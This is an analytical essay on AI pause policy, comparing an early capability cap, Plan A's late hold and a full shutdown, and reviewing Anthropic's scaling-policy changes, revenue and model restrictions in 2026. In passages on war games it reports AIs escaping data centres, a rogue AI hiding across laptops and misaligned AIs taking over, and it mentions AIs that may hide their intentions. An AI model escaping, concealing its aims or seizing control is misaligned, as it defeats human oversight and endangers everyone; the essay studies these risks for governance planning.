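A reader of the launch post imagined how regulators might miss an advance in AI capability. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American agency that should investigate has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because an offshore data centre was harming fish. By the time the president hears about it, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. People who have dealt with a regulator will recognise parts of this story. A halt would avoid the problem while it lasted, but afterwards the same agencies would have to start judging cases like this one.

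The same reader proposed a much harsher variant, in which the great powers destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, so a government that changed its mind could do little to reverse the limit before the next government took over. Such a limit would need very few loyal supporters. But the reader also thought that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If so, people would gradually lose the AI services they already had, and politicians would have to defend a policy that made daily life worse.

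Kokotajlo called this proposal plausibly as good as Plan A, or better, but he worried about a secret project. He imagined a world in 2040 that has learned to live without much computing, while diplomats argue endlessly about how to restart AI safely. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would have a far greater advantage there than in a world full of data centres.

A milder form of this worry applies to any early cap. As Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, governments that let their public projects advance can try to stay ahead of a secret one, but if the public projects stop advancing, a large secret project will eventually overtake them. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. Fear of a secret project could lead a government to abandon a cap even if its voters were happy with it.

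### Would it be harder to stop at human level?

Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that waiting would make a pause politically harder, because human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would be strongly tempted to continue and their lobbyists would fight hard against any pause.

Kokotajlo puts the value of automating the whole economy at around $40 trillion a year. Under a late hold, AI companies would already be collecting part of that sum and could spend some of it on lobbying, so Dickens is surely right that they would have more money to fight a limit later. It is much less clear that they would also have more to gain from breaking it. An early cap would keep them from almost all of the income from automation as well as the profits from superintelligence, while a late hold would mainly keep them from the profits from superintelligence.

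His argument about secret research is more convincing. An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up work on more capable AI, and it will probably be better at capability work because progress there is easier to measure. If "someone in a garage" with the latest model can do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will have trouble finding the project. Limits on chips would still slow that person down, but inspectors would have to watch almost anyone, rather than the tens of thousands of people in MIRI's estimate. This argument holds even if voters and companies sincerely support the limit.

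Dickens also doubts that developers would judge the danger fairly. Some people in AI safety hope that a careful company will keep its lead until the last moment, then use it to work on safety. That company would be choosing between a certain loss of profit and an uncertain catastrophe, which a rival might cause anyway. With so much money at stake, its managers would be under pressure to believe that the next step was safe. Dickens says this applies more to a company that stops alone than to a coordinated pause. If governments enforced the pause, officials would make the decision, and their judgement might suffer in the same way if their budgets had come to depend on AI.

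His last reason is that nobody can plan for an economy in which cheap, fast AI copies have replaced human labour. A plan to pause after that happens assumes that parliaments, companies and alliances will still work roughly as they do now. This is a fair criticism of Plan A, which depends on elections and regulators continuing to function while most people lose their jobs. But it doesn't show that the changes would make people less willing to stop.

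They might make people more willing, as Dickens points out. He thinks the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it far more if it took people's jobs, perhaps enough to outweigh the money on the other side. He hopes this is true but doesn't think it justifies waiting.

Even if unemployment did produce that anger, a limit on capability might not satisfy it. A person who has lost a job to AI gains nothing when governments forbid a smarter AI, since the existing one can still do the work. Unemployed workers might instead ask for a ban on using AI in their trade, or for a share of the profits. An early cap, by contrast, would protect many jobs that AI can't yet do. Workers in those jobs would have a direct interest in the limit if they believed the next model would replace them.

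### Katja Grace's case for a first pause

In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace replies to people who want a pause, but not yet. Some of them assume that society has a limited stock of willingness to pause and should save it for when it matters. Grace thinks a pause now would make a later one more likely. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a working example would show them otherwise. A first pause would also leave behind the inspectors, rules and habits that a second would need. She argues that if pausing AI is the most important thing governments will ever do, they should not be trying it for the first time when everything depends on it.

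She adds that governments can't stop AI at the exact moment they choose, because AI keeps improving while they arrange a pause. She also thinks much of the public hates AI but feels powerless, having accepted that technology is unstoppable. In her view, people would demand more if they saw their institutions stop it once.

Her readers raised the Covid pandemic as a counterexample. Governments learned a lot about vaccines between 2020 and 2022, but many people came to resent the restrictions, and opponents had years to organise. Another reader answered that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. That seems right if the pause leaves existing products alone, though people would notice if their pension funds fell with the stock market. A third reader feared that powerful interests would say an early pause had achieved little, and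 put the odds of an early pause helping a later one at about 50–50.

During this discussion, the American government was holding back some new models from release. One reader took this as evidence that Washington could stop AI development quickly in an emergency, so there was less need for practice. But the companies could still develop the models they were not allowed to release, and another reader thought a pause of that kind was worse than useless. The delays show that a government can act fast against a product, but stopping research inside several companies, and satisfying China that it has stopped, would take much longer.

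Announcing a late hold in advance might also speed up the race to reach it. A commenter on *Pausing AI ASAP is preferable to agreeing to pause at some…*, a 2026 post in the same debate, discussed the worry that companies would borrow heavily, hire staff and buy compute to get as far as they could before the deadline. Another commenter pointed out that even an immediate pause needs a date, since nobody can shut down every training run at once. A deadline two weeks away gives companies much less time to rush than one five years away.

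### What people would gain from frozen AI

Most of these arguments are about starting a pause. Fear might be enough to start one, but it would probably fade if the cap worked and nothing terrible happened. Grace responds to several arguments for waiting, including that the public may turn against pausing if a pause requires large sacrifices and AI then seems harmless. After five years without a disaster, supporters of an early cap would need to show how people were benefiting from it.

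Proposals to stop early would have had little to offer in 2023, but they have more now because the AI they would freeze is much better. Kokotajlo therefore guesses that even frozen AI would bring a change on the scale of the internet. The commenters on *Pausing AI ASAP* also expected further gains from better instructions, better connections to company systems and more skilful users. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post would be content to let the AI of 2026 spread for 50 to 100 years, like a second, bigger computer revolution, with exceptions to the freeze for a few narrow uses such as drug development.

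As a rough illustration, if frozen AI left American output 20 per cent higher after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, that would be an extra 0.9 per cent a year. With output at about $90,000 per person, the gain would be about $800 each in the first year and $18,000 a year by the twentieth. That is large by ordinary standards, but Plan A's dividend would start at two and a half times the final figure.

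So an early cap no longer means giving up most of what people ordinarily think of as progress. It does mean giving up the much greater wealth that Plan A forecasts, but most voters have never seen such wealth and many would not believe in it, so they may not miss it much, at least at first.

However, these gains would give people more reason to support AI than to support the cap, and the gains would probably slow. Once businesses had found most of the good uses for a fixed model, perhaps after 10 or 15 years, each year would bring smaller gains. By then fear would have had a long time to fade, and people would be more likely to wonder what the next model could do.

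Some groups would gain from the limit itself. They include workers whose jobs AI can't yet do, and software firms that build products on existing models and would no longer have to worry that the next model would make those products unnecessary. China would gain because the limit would let it catch up with the United States. The inspectors and officials who ran the system would owe their careers to it. These groups are smaller than the population that Plan A would pay, but they have a clearer interest in keeping capability where it is.

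The early crash in share prices might also help the cap last, once the crash was over. The reader who proposed destroying the chip industry thought the crash, and the outcry from business, would be among the main political obstacles to starting. Plan A would face this obstacle too, because it begins with a halt of uncertain length. The reader estimated that announcing it would cause a crash 30 to 50 per cent as large. Under a long early cap, however, the investors who expected superhuman AI would already have taken their losses. AI companies would be ordinary firms selling a mature product, with less money to spend on changing the law.

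### Could an early cap become permanent?

Most critics of an early cap think it would end too soon, but Matthew Barnett warned in 2023 that temporary bans can become permanent. He put the chance of an indefinite pause in AI at 10 to 50 per cent, defining it as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good.

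Some of the moratoriums he looked at did end quickly. Scientists voluntarily paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and soon lifted the pause. But the pause in nuclear tests that began in 1958 led to the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground, and bans on human cloning have also lasted. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor.

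He gave several reasons why a pause in AI might go the same way. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, particularly if it might be hiding its intentions, so a government that waited for proof could wait for decades. A longer pause would also mean a bigger jump in capability when it ended, which would make leaders more reluctant to end it. And people with other motives, such as protecting their jobs, could take over the campaign for a pause from those who only wanted time for safety research.

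If Barnett is right, an early cap could last without paying anybody, because someone would have to decide to end it and accept the blame if things went wrong. The conditions in MIRI's draft would work this way, since they put the burden of proof on those who want to resume. The compromise version of Plan S would be easier to end, because companies could treat the third or fifth year as a promised end date. But the German suspension also had an end date, which didn't hold.

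Barnett was much less confident that a pause could last internationally. He compared AI to tax havens, which survive because a country can get rich by refusing to cooperate with the others, and he expected the rewards from AI to be far larger. He also thought that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations. That is the largest run MIRI's draft would permit, so the treaty would depend more and more on its ban on research. Barnett thought that keeping such a ban in place for several decades would probably take a global police state, which would be obvious even to people who had hardly noticed the cap when it began.

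## Which agreement would break down sooner

People who favour Plan A and people who favour a shutdown (Plan S) both want governments to restrain AI companies, and both think that making superintelligence safe would take years. They disagree most about how long an agreement would last. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his main objection to Plan S is that it probably wouldn't hold, and that AI progress would then resume at full speed. He would see a strong argument for something much more like Plan S if he became convinced that governments could make stable deals lasting decades.

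### Lifland's estimate

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the risk of "deal decline" within five years at roughly 35 to 40 per cent. A deal declines if it dissolves or becomes badly impaired while still nominally in force, and he thinks these two outcomes contribute about equally to the risk. The estimate is his own, and he gives it wide error bars.

That figure is for an international slowdown or pause in general. His comparison of the two plans is a separate guess without a number. He thinks decline is more likely under Plan S, because better AI would help people develop technologies that stabilise the deal. He isn't confident, since progress in AI could also be destabilising, and he expects that racing to AI at the level of top experts would destabilise a deal more than Plan A's slower progress.

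Much of Lifland's case for Plan A would hold even if he were wrong about this. If either deal collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had three years of help from steadily better AIs, while researchers under Plan S would have had the same time but got much less done. If decline were very unlikely, Lifland would rate the plans about equal, with Plan S possibly ahead. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

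Plan A also puts the chance that its deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50 per cent. Combined with the middle of Lifland's range, this roughly implies that 62 per cent of deals would survive five years and 50 per cent would survive ten. The yearly risk would therefore fall from about 9 per cent in the first five years to a little over 4 per cent in the next five. That fits the idea that better AI makes a deal steadier, but the same pattern would appear if some deals were weak from the start and failed early, leaving only the strong ones.

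### Could better AI hold a deal together?

AI could help most by making it harder to cheat. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, discusses powerful AIs that enforce the agreement and lie detectors that work reliably on people. If such detectors existed, a leader would need a good excuse to refuse the test. The review adds that AI would be fairly weak at enforcement when the deal began. If more than a third of deals decline within five years, many would fail before AI was good enough to save them.

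Some of the useful tools may not need more capable AI. Kokotajlo described an auditing device that Chinese inspectors could plug into an American data centre. Chinese AIs on the device would check everything running there and report only whether anyone was breaking the rules. The inspectors would then destroy the device so no secrets could leave with it. Americans would inspect Chinese data centres in the same way. Nobody has built this device yet, but governments could work on it under an early cap too.

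A complete stop is even easier to check, because inspectors could visit the data centres today and feel that the chips were cold. But idle chips earn nothing, so this would suit only a short halt. For a longer deal, Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

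Better AI might also improve how voters and officials reason, which would help a deal survive bad arguments against it. Raymond Arnold, whom Mowshowitz cites on how much depends on how long a deal lasts, doubts that this improvement requires smarter models. He thinks what's mainly missing is people willing to design social media and similar systems well. His example is community notes, which let users add corrections to misleading posts and did not require language models. If he is right, capping AI early would do little to prevent better reasoning.

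A lie detector would not protect a deal from threats that involve no cheating. A new president could withdraw openly. In Kokotajlo's example, a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI leads both countries to stop sharing their research.

### One rule or many judgements

Arnold's main reply to Lifland is that Plan S would be much easier to carry out because it needs only one rule: no new AI until there is very strong agreement that training it is a good idea. He thinks nobody has worked out how regulators could reliably tell a good safety case from a bad one, which they would have to do repeatedly under Plan A. In his view, Plan A basically makes sense only if governance is surprisingly good, and he would feel safer about it if corruption in the American government fell sharply after the 2028 election. He also wants several years in which people get used to treating the training of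 a new AI as a dangerous act.

Lifland accepts that a halt would be harder to get wrong, but that doesn't mean it would be harder to abandon. A simple rule makes a breach easy to see without making anyone more willing to obey.

Each judgement under Plan A would also give governments something to dispute. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that the plan has elaborate arrangements for destroying compute but no procedure for settling disputes before then. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. International agreements are usually meant to narrow what countries can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does, and the critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A procedure would be hard to agree on, because Washington and Beijing would probably not accept the same one, and neither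 would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even muddling through would be a significant improvement on the current situation. That is a good answer to someone who would otherwise let the race continue, but a poor one to a supporter of Plan S.

The disputes could matter even if each was unlikely to end the deal. If there were ten serious ones a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending it, the combined probability would be almost 10 per cent a year, which is as large as Lifland's whole estimate. An early cap should produce fewer disputes, at least until someone proposed lifting it.

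The same critic doubts that the threat to destroy compute would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Radar can show whether a country has launched its missiles, but the warning that an AI project had become dangerous would come from experts, who often disagree. A government might also carry out the threat for reasons other than safety. If China's economy relied less on AI chips than America's, for example, Chinese leaders might decide they would gain from destroying both countries' compute. American leaders could foresee this and refuse to sign.

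A commenter who prefers Plan S also objected that scaling AI further might weaken a deal because it goes past a natural "Schelling fence". The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate on an option that stands out to all of them. "No new models" stands out in this way. "No models better than top experts" is less clear, because governments would have to agree on how to measure experts and AIs, and a country that had allowed four increases in capability would find it awkward to explain why the fifth was unacceptable.

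This worry is reasonable, but the early limit isn't a perfectly natural stopping point either. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues needs two compute thresholds and a ban on some research to define it. Human level might even have an advantage, because voters who have never heard of a training run can understand a rule that machines must not become smarter than people.

The clearer advantage of an early line is that people would notice if a government crossed it. Lifland estimates that about half of all declines would be impairments, in which the agreement survives on paper. Under a ban, a large new training run is obviously a breach. Under Plan A, regulators would routinely approve more capable AIs, so a captured regulator might look much like a good one until something went wrong. However, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, thinks it would still do some good if governments implemented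 it partially or badly, and that poor versions could improve.

### An earlier argument over MIRI's draft

The two sides argued about this when discussing MIRI's draft treaty, before Plan A appeared. A supporter of continuing to scale under control worried mainly about how much could change during a 30-year pause. This supporter reported that such agreements often broke down in war games, and wanted measures that would make the agreement harder to leave.

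A defender of the shutdown thought the two plans were more similar than they looked. Nobody expected governments to adopt either one immediately. They would begin with easier measures, and once they had done everything Plan A requires, a shutdown would take only two or three more steps. If the treaty's governing body later let development resume, the world would return to something like Plan A.

Timing might make the plans even more alike. Another comment in the discussion suggested that a treaty could take three years to begin, even after a very successful campaign, and that by then AI would have basically reached the limit of what was safe. If so, an early cap and a late hold would stop AI at nearly the same level, and the choice between them would matter little. It would matter more if governments acted within a year.

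The supporter of controlled scaling thought a shutdown was probably a bit harder to achieve politically, but conceded that even this wasn't obvious. A shutdown would appeal more to people who dislike technology, whereas Plan A would automate large parts of the economy.

People's reasons for supporting a deal affect whether it lasts as well as whether it starts. Under Plan A, people who had voted for restraint because they disliked AI would see it take most of the jobs within a few years, and could reasonably feel cheated. The deal would then need to win new supporters through the dividend before it lost too many of the old ones. A shutdown would give its first supporters roughly what they had voted for, although they might lose interest once AI no longer frightened them.

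No one has good evidence about how these groups would behave. Kokotajlo's team asked many people about political feasibility and got varied answers. Kokotajlo thinks people in Washington know what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after a few more years of AI.

### About a hundred games

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 role-playing exercises on how governments and companies might handle advanced AI. Most begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. Each player represents a person or organization, such as a president or a company, and tries to do what they would really do. Each exercise lasts six or seven turns, which cover about a year.

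These games usually turn into a race among countries and companies, and superintelligent AIs exist by the end. The public gets very angry but rarely achieves much. After a shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, leaders often reverse course and cooperate to shut AI down, but usually too late. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they might be unable to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the human chief executives told them to go faster.

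In three or four games, countries had closed most data centres under an international agreement and were preparing to rebuild AI slowly. The United States, China or both were running a secret project on smuggled chips. A rogue AI, whose escape had prompted the agreement, was hiding on one collection of laptops after another. These games would have been a good test of whether an agreement can last, but the players ran out of time.

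The ten or so exercises that began with something like Plan A went better, but their organisers assumed that the United States and China had informally agreed to try it. In a recent game, a new administration lifted the limits on compute, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo's explanation was that there was no research transparency, few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs could not do alignment research themselves.

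That failure supports Lifland's case, because the restrictions used up several years and produced little safety work. It is also a warning about Plan A, since the players started with Plan A and ended up with something cruder.

The exercises can't show which plan would last longer, though. Kokotajlo described two kinds of starting point, and neither was a shutdown that both countries had already agreed to. Ten games are also very few, since even if three of ten random trials failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. These games weren't random trials, because the person playing the AIs often decided whether they were aligned. The players also hadn't spent ten years living on a dividend or watching a rival get richer.

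A game's assumptions can decide its result. A participant in two other games said that the humans won easily in one, where a competent American government that was very worried about AI led a long pause. The AIs won easily in the other, where China was the competent and worried country. The participant attributed this to China having less compute and less influence, and so less power to bring about a treaty.

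### Work done or time survived

We can ask how much the effect of usefulness on a deal would matter without knowing what that effect is. The following figures are illustrative, not a forecast.

If the chance that a deal declines within five years is 37.5 per cent, the middle of Lifland's range, and the risk stays constant, the decline rate is about 0.094 a year. The chance of surviving five years is 62.5 per cent, so the chance of surviving ten is 62.5 per cent of 62.5 per cent, or 39 per cent. Counting those that fail early, deals would hold for an average of 6.5 years of the decade.

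Suppose that an early cap declines at this rate, and that AI's greater usefulness under a late hold either doubles or halves the rate.

| Effect of usefulness | Decline rate per year | Chance of lasting ten years | Average years of hold in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the rate | 0.047 | 63% | 8.0 |
| No effect | 0.094 | 39% | 6.5 |
| Doubles the rate | 0.188 | 15% | 4.5 |

If usefulness doubles the rate, the late hold loses about two years on average. It would still produce more safety work in total if each of its years produced more than about 1.44 times as much as a year under the early cap. The workforce of AI researchers that Kokotajlo hopes for would easily produce more than that. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly treats the effort that goes into safety, and how much extra developers can afford to spend on safer designs, as more important goals than the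 length of the slowdown.

The commenter who raised the Schelling fence doubts that the bar is so easy to meet. In their experience, the things AIs do well, or soon will, are not what limits the best alignment research. If progress depends on a few rare ideas that AIs can't supply, even a huge increase in routine work might not make a year 1.44 times as productive.

Comparing total work also favours the late hold, because it counts unfinished research, and half a solution to alignment may be worth little. If a research programme would take ten years under the early cap, the cap would have a 39 per cent chance of lasting long enough to finish it. If research went 1.44 times as fast under the late hold, the programme would take about seven years, but with the doubled rate of decline the hold would have only a 27 per cent chance of lasting that long. Research would have to go twice as fast for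 the chances to be equal. At three times the speed, the programme would take three years and four months, and the hold would have a 53 per cent chance of lasting until it was finished.

Some goals take a fixed number of years, however capable the AIs are. One is the long record of success that MIRI's draft requires of alignment researchers, since no number of AIs can produce a ten-year record in four years. Institutions and voters may also need time to get used to AI. These goals depend on the agreement lasting the decade, and doubling its rate of breakdown cuts the chance of that from 39 to 15 per cent.

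These figures somewhat understate how long Plan A would last, because AI would take about five years to reach the level of top experts. If the rate of breakdown doubled only after that, the deal would have a 24 per cent chance of lasting ten years and would hold for six on average. Plan A would then need to produce only about 1.08 times as much work per year as an early cap.

If usefulness halves the rate instead, most of this conflict disappears. The late hold lasts longer, and it produces more work in total even if each year is almost a fifth less productive. Lifland guesses that the effect runs in this direction, but he doesn't say how large it would be.

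Halving the rate of breakdown may be much harder than doubling it. Suppose half of that rate is due to wars, elections and other events that would happen however useful AI was. Making AI more useful would double the total rate if it tripled the other half, but would halve the total only if it eliminated that half, which includes lobbying, cheating and disputes over what is safe.

The figures also give each year that a deal holds the same value, however the deal ends. A late hold would end with AI already at the level of top experts and, as Davidson warned in his Forethought article, with a lot of extra compute ready for a race. An early cap that let companies keep building data centres would also leave extra compute, but its AIs would have further to go before they were dangerous. People might then have months to notice the collapse and respond, rather than the days they might have under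 Plan A.

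## What AI companies did with their own limits as revenue grew

Dickens predicts that companies will fight harder against a pause as AI becomes more valuable. Some evidence already exists to test this, because AI companies have set limits on themselves since 2023 while their revenue has multiplied. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most useful case because it once promised in writing to stop training under certain conditions, and its stock market listing in November 2026 obliged it to publish its accounts.

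A company's promise is weaker than a treaty because it doesn't bind the company's rivals and the company can rewrite it at any time. We should therefore expect it to fail sooner than a limit that governments enforce on everyone. Anthropic's record still helps show which limits a company gives up as they become more expensive, and which it keeps or asks for.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would need, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

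The promise set no maximum level of AI capability, so a company that always had its safeguards ready could have kept advancing its AI forever. The promise would cost money and do good only when safety work fell behind.

Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy contains a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports with some outside review, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

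This is the reasoning in Carlsmith's example of the two rival countries, where holding back makes sense only if the other side does too. It may well be correct, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023 and made the promise anyway. Since then, it had become less hopeful that others would follow, and keeping the promise had become much more expensive.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, which seems too strong, since the promise lasted 29 months and Anthropic openly announced its end. But the policy has become less stable. Anthropic published four versions in the 20 months to May 2025, then five between February and July 2026, according to the dates in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The pensions Pierson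 described became hard to change because people had planned their lives around them, and nobody can plan that way around a limit that its owner revises every month or so.

### What a pause would have cost

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly the revenue it could lose by limiting its AI grew. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue for the third quarter of 2025, the second and third quarters of 2026, and the first half of 2026. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives revenue for the first quarter of 2026.

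| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | What happened to its limits |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | The promise to pause is in force |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Anthropic removes the promise |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | It withholds its best model from the public, then releases a version with safeguards |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Its chief executive calls for slower progress across the industry |

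In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so a pause could not have cost it more than that per quarter. If a pause had frozen revenue at the level of early 2026, the company would have lost $6.8 billion in the second quarter alone. The actual loss would have been smaller, since the company would have kept gaining customers for its existing models, but the pressure to break any promise to pause was clearly rising fast.

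Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before most of its revenue arrived, and called for a slowdown when revenue was the highest it had ever been, so its restraint did not simply disappear as revenue grew. Expected revenue might explain why it dropped the promise, since a pause would have threatened future sales even while current sales were modest. In December 2025, when investors valued the company at $183 billion, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, already thought it might well overtake OpenAI in revenue within a year, according to Fortune (2026).

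Competition would also explain the decision, even if revenue played no part. A poorer Anthropic facing the same rivals might have dropped the promise sooner, because it would have been less able to withstand falling behind. The political climate had also changed. Companies had more reason to limit themselves before others did in 2023, when they could expect governments to make safety rules for everyone, than in early 2026, when such rules looked further away. We can't separate these causes using one decision by one company.

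### Contracts and shareholders

By November 2026 Anthropic had also signed spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. Rijo says the payments will fall due over the next two decades. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over 20 years, the payments would take about two-thirds of that revenue each year.

A company with these bills cannot easily stop growing. Anthropic's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter came largely from renting $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs more than booking it years ahead. Pausing training alone would leave Anthropic with the same bills and fewer customers. If training stopped everywhere, it could use the compute it had bought to serve its customers without losing them to a rival's better model. The contracts therefore give Anthropic a strong reason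 to resist pausing alone, but a weaker reason to resist a pause that covers every company.

Anthropic's new shareholders have limited direct power. The company raised $81 billion in its IPO on 19 November and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the company must by law weigh shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Investors who disliked a pause could sell their shares but could not vote the managers out.

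Commercial pressure would instead come from sources such as customers who can switch to a rival and employees whose savings are in the company's shares. The employees may matter most, because they and the founders can together overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The final decision to accept a costly limit would therefore belong to people who probably own many Anthropic shares, although many of them joined because they cared about safety.

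### A threshold that did not require stopping

Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In one version of the test, the company asks whether it is making, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. AI use must plausibly account for a large part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from more staff or compute would not count. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further.

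*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors about this in three filings. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and Rijo found a new statement that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen its current models do.

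The acceleration had been close to the limit for months. Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the limit by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, thought it probably had not.

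Crossing the line does not commit Anthropic to a pause. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to keep closer records of AI development inside the company, use AI systems to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AIs, and do more security research and alignment testing. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

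Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met just before selling shares. But the declaration didn't require it to stop anything, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can expect lawsuits. If the policy had still required a pause, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have been worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the calculation. Companies would have the same incentive under an international limit on the speed of AI research, so outsiders would need to see the evidence. Anthropic redacted some of its evidence, including forecasts for future models, because it said the information could help others speed up.

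The threshold is also close to a business goal. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use its AI to improve its AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A limit on this work would block that plan.

### A six-week delay

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, but a month later it did so slightly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety work, while customers kept all their existing products.

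Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so they now improve about as much on those tasks in six weeks as they did in three months then. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by January.

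This delay is the closest thing to a hold in the record, though it is very short. It differs from the old promise because Anthropic chose its length and can end it whenever it is satisfied. Anthropic may also have had ordinary business reasons to wait. Extra compute is so expensive that a company might not mind using its chips for paying customers for another six weeks.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced. The rise added about $260 billion to the company's value. The price had been volatile since the listing and had fallen below the $83 offer price only the week before, so one day's rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay. OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits on the same day, and investors may have welcomed the prospect of a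 slower, less expensive race. But if shareholders always punished restraint, we would expect the shares to have fallen that day.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This gap is a rough measure of how much competition reduces restraint, even at a company that says it wants more.

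### The model that Anthropic kept from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. The company believed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave nearly 50 partners access so that they could repair important software first. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a full technical report on a model without putting the model on the market. The company announced no plans to put Mythos Preview on the market.

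After the public had waited about nine weeks, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It is a model of the same class, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking or sensitive questions in biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that in April the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough. The partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

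The American government then placed export controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that the model became unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic apologised to customers and said it was working to restore access. Anthropic later announced that the controls had been lifted and that a set of American organisations could use the model again with the government's approval. Glasswing had by then spread to more than fifteen countries, so partners abroad were more exposed to such controls than American partners.

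At least some of the pressure for wider access came from Anthropic itself, which said when it released Mythos 5 that it aimed to open the model to more users. But the restriction had not completely ended by November, when the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted defenders of computer systems and to life scientists.

All of this limited who could use the models, but Anthropic kept developing them. It trained and released two better versions of Mythos while access was restricted. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would obey a hold.

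Anthropic's second quarter provides some evidence about how much revenue a limit costs a company. Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for about ten of the quarter's thirteen weeks, and its revenue still more than doubled. Customers could buy other Claude models, and no other company sold anything that made those models look useless. A restriction is much easier to keep when the company has a good substitute to sell, as every company would under an enforced hold.

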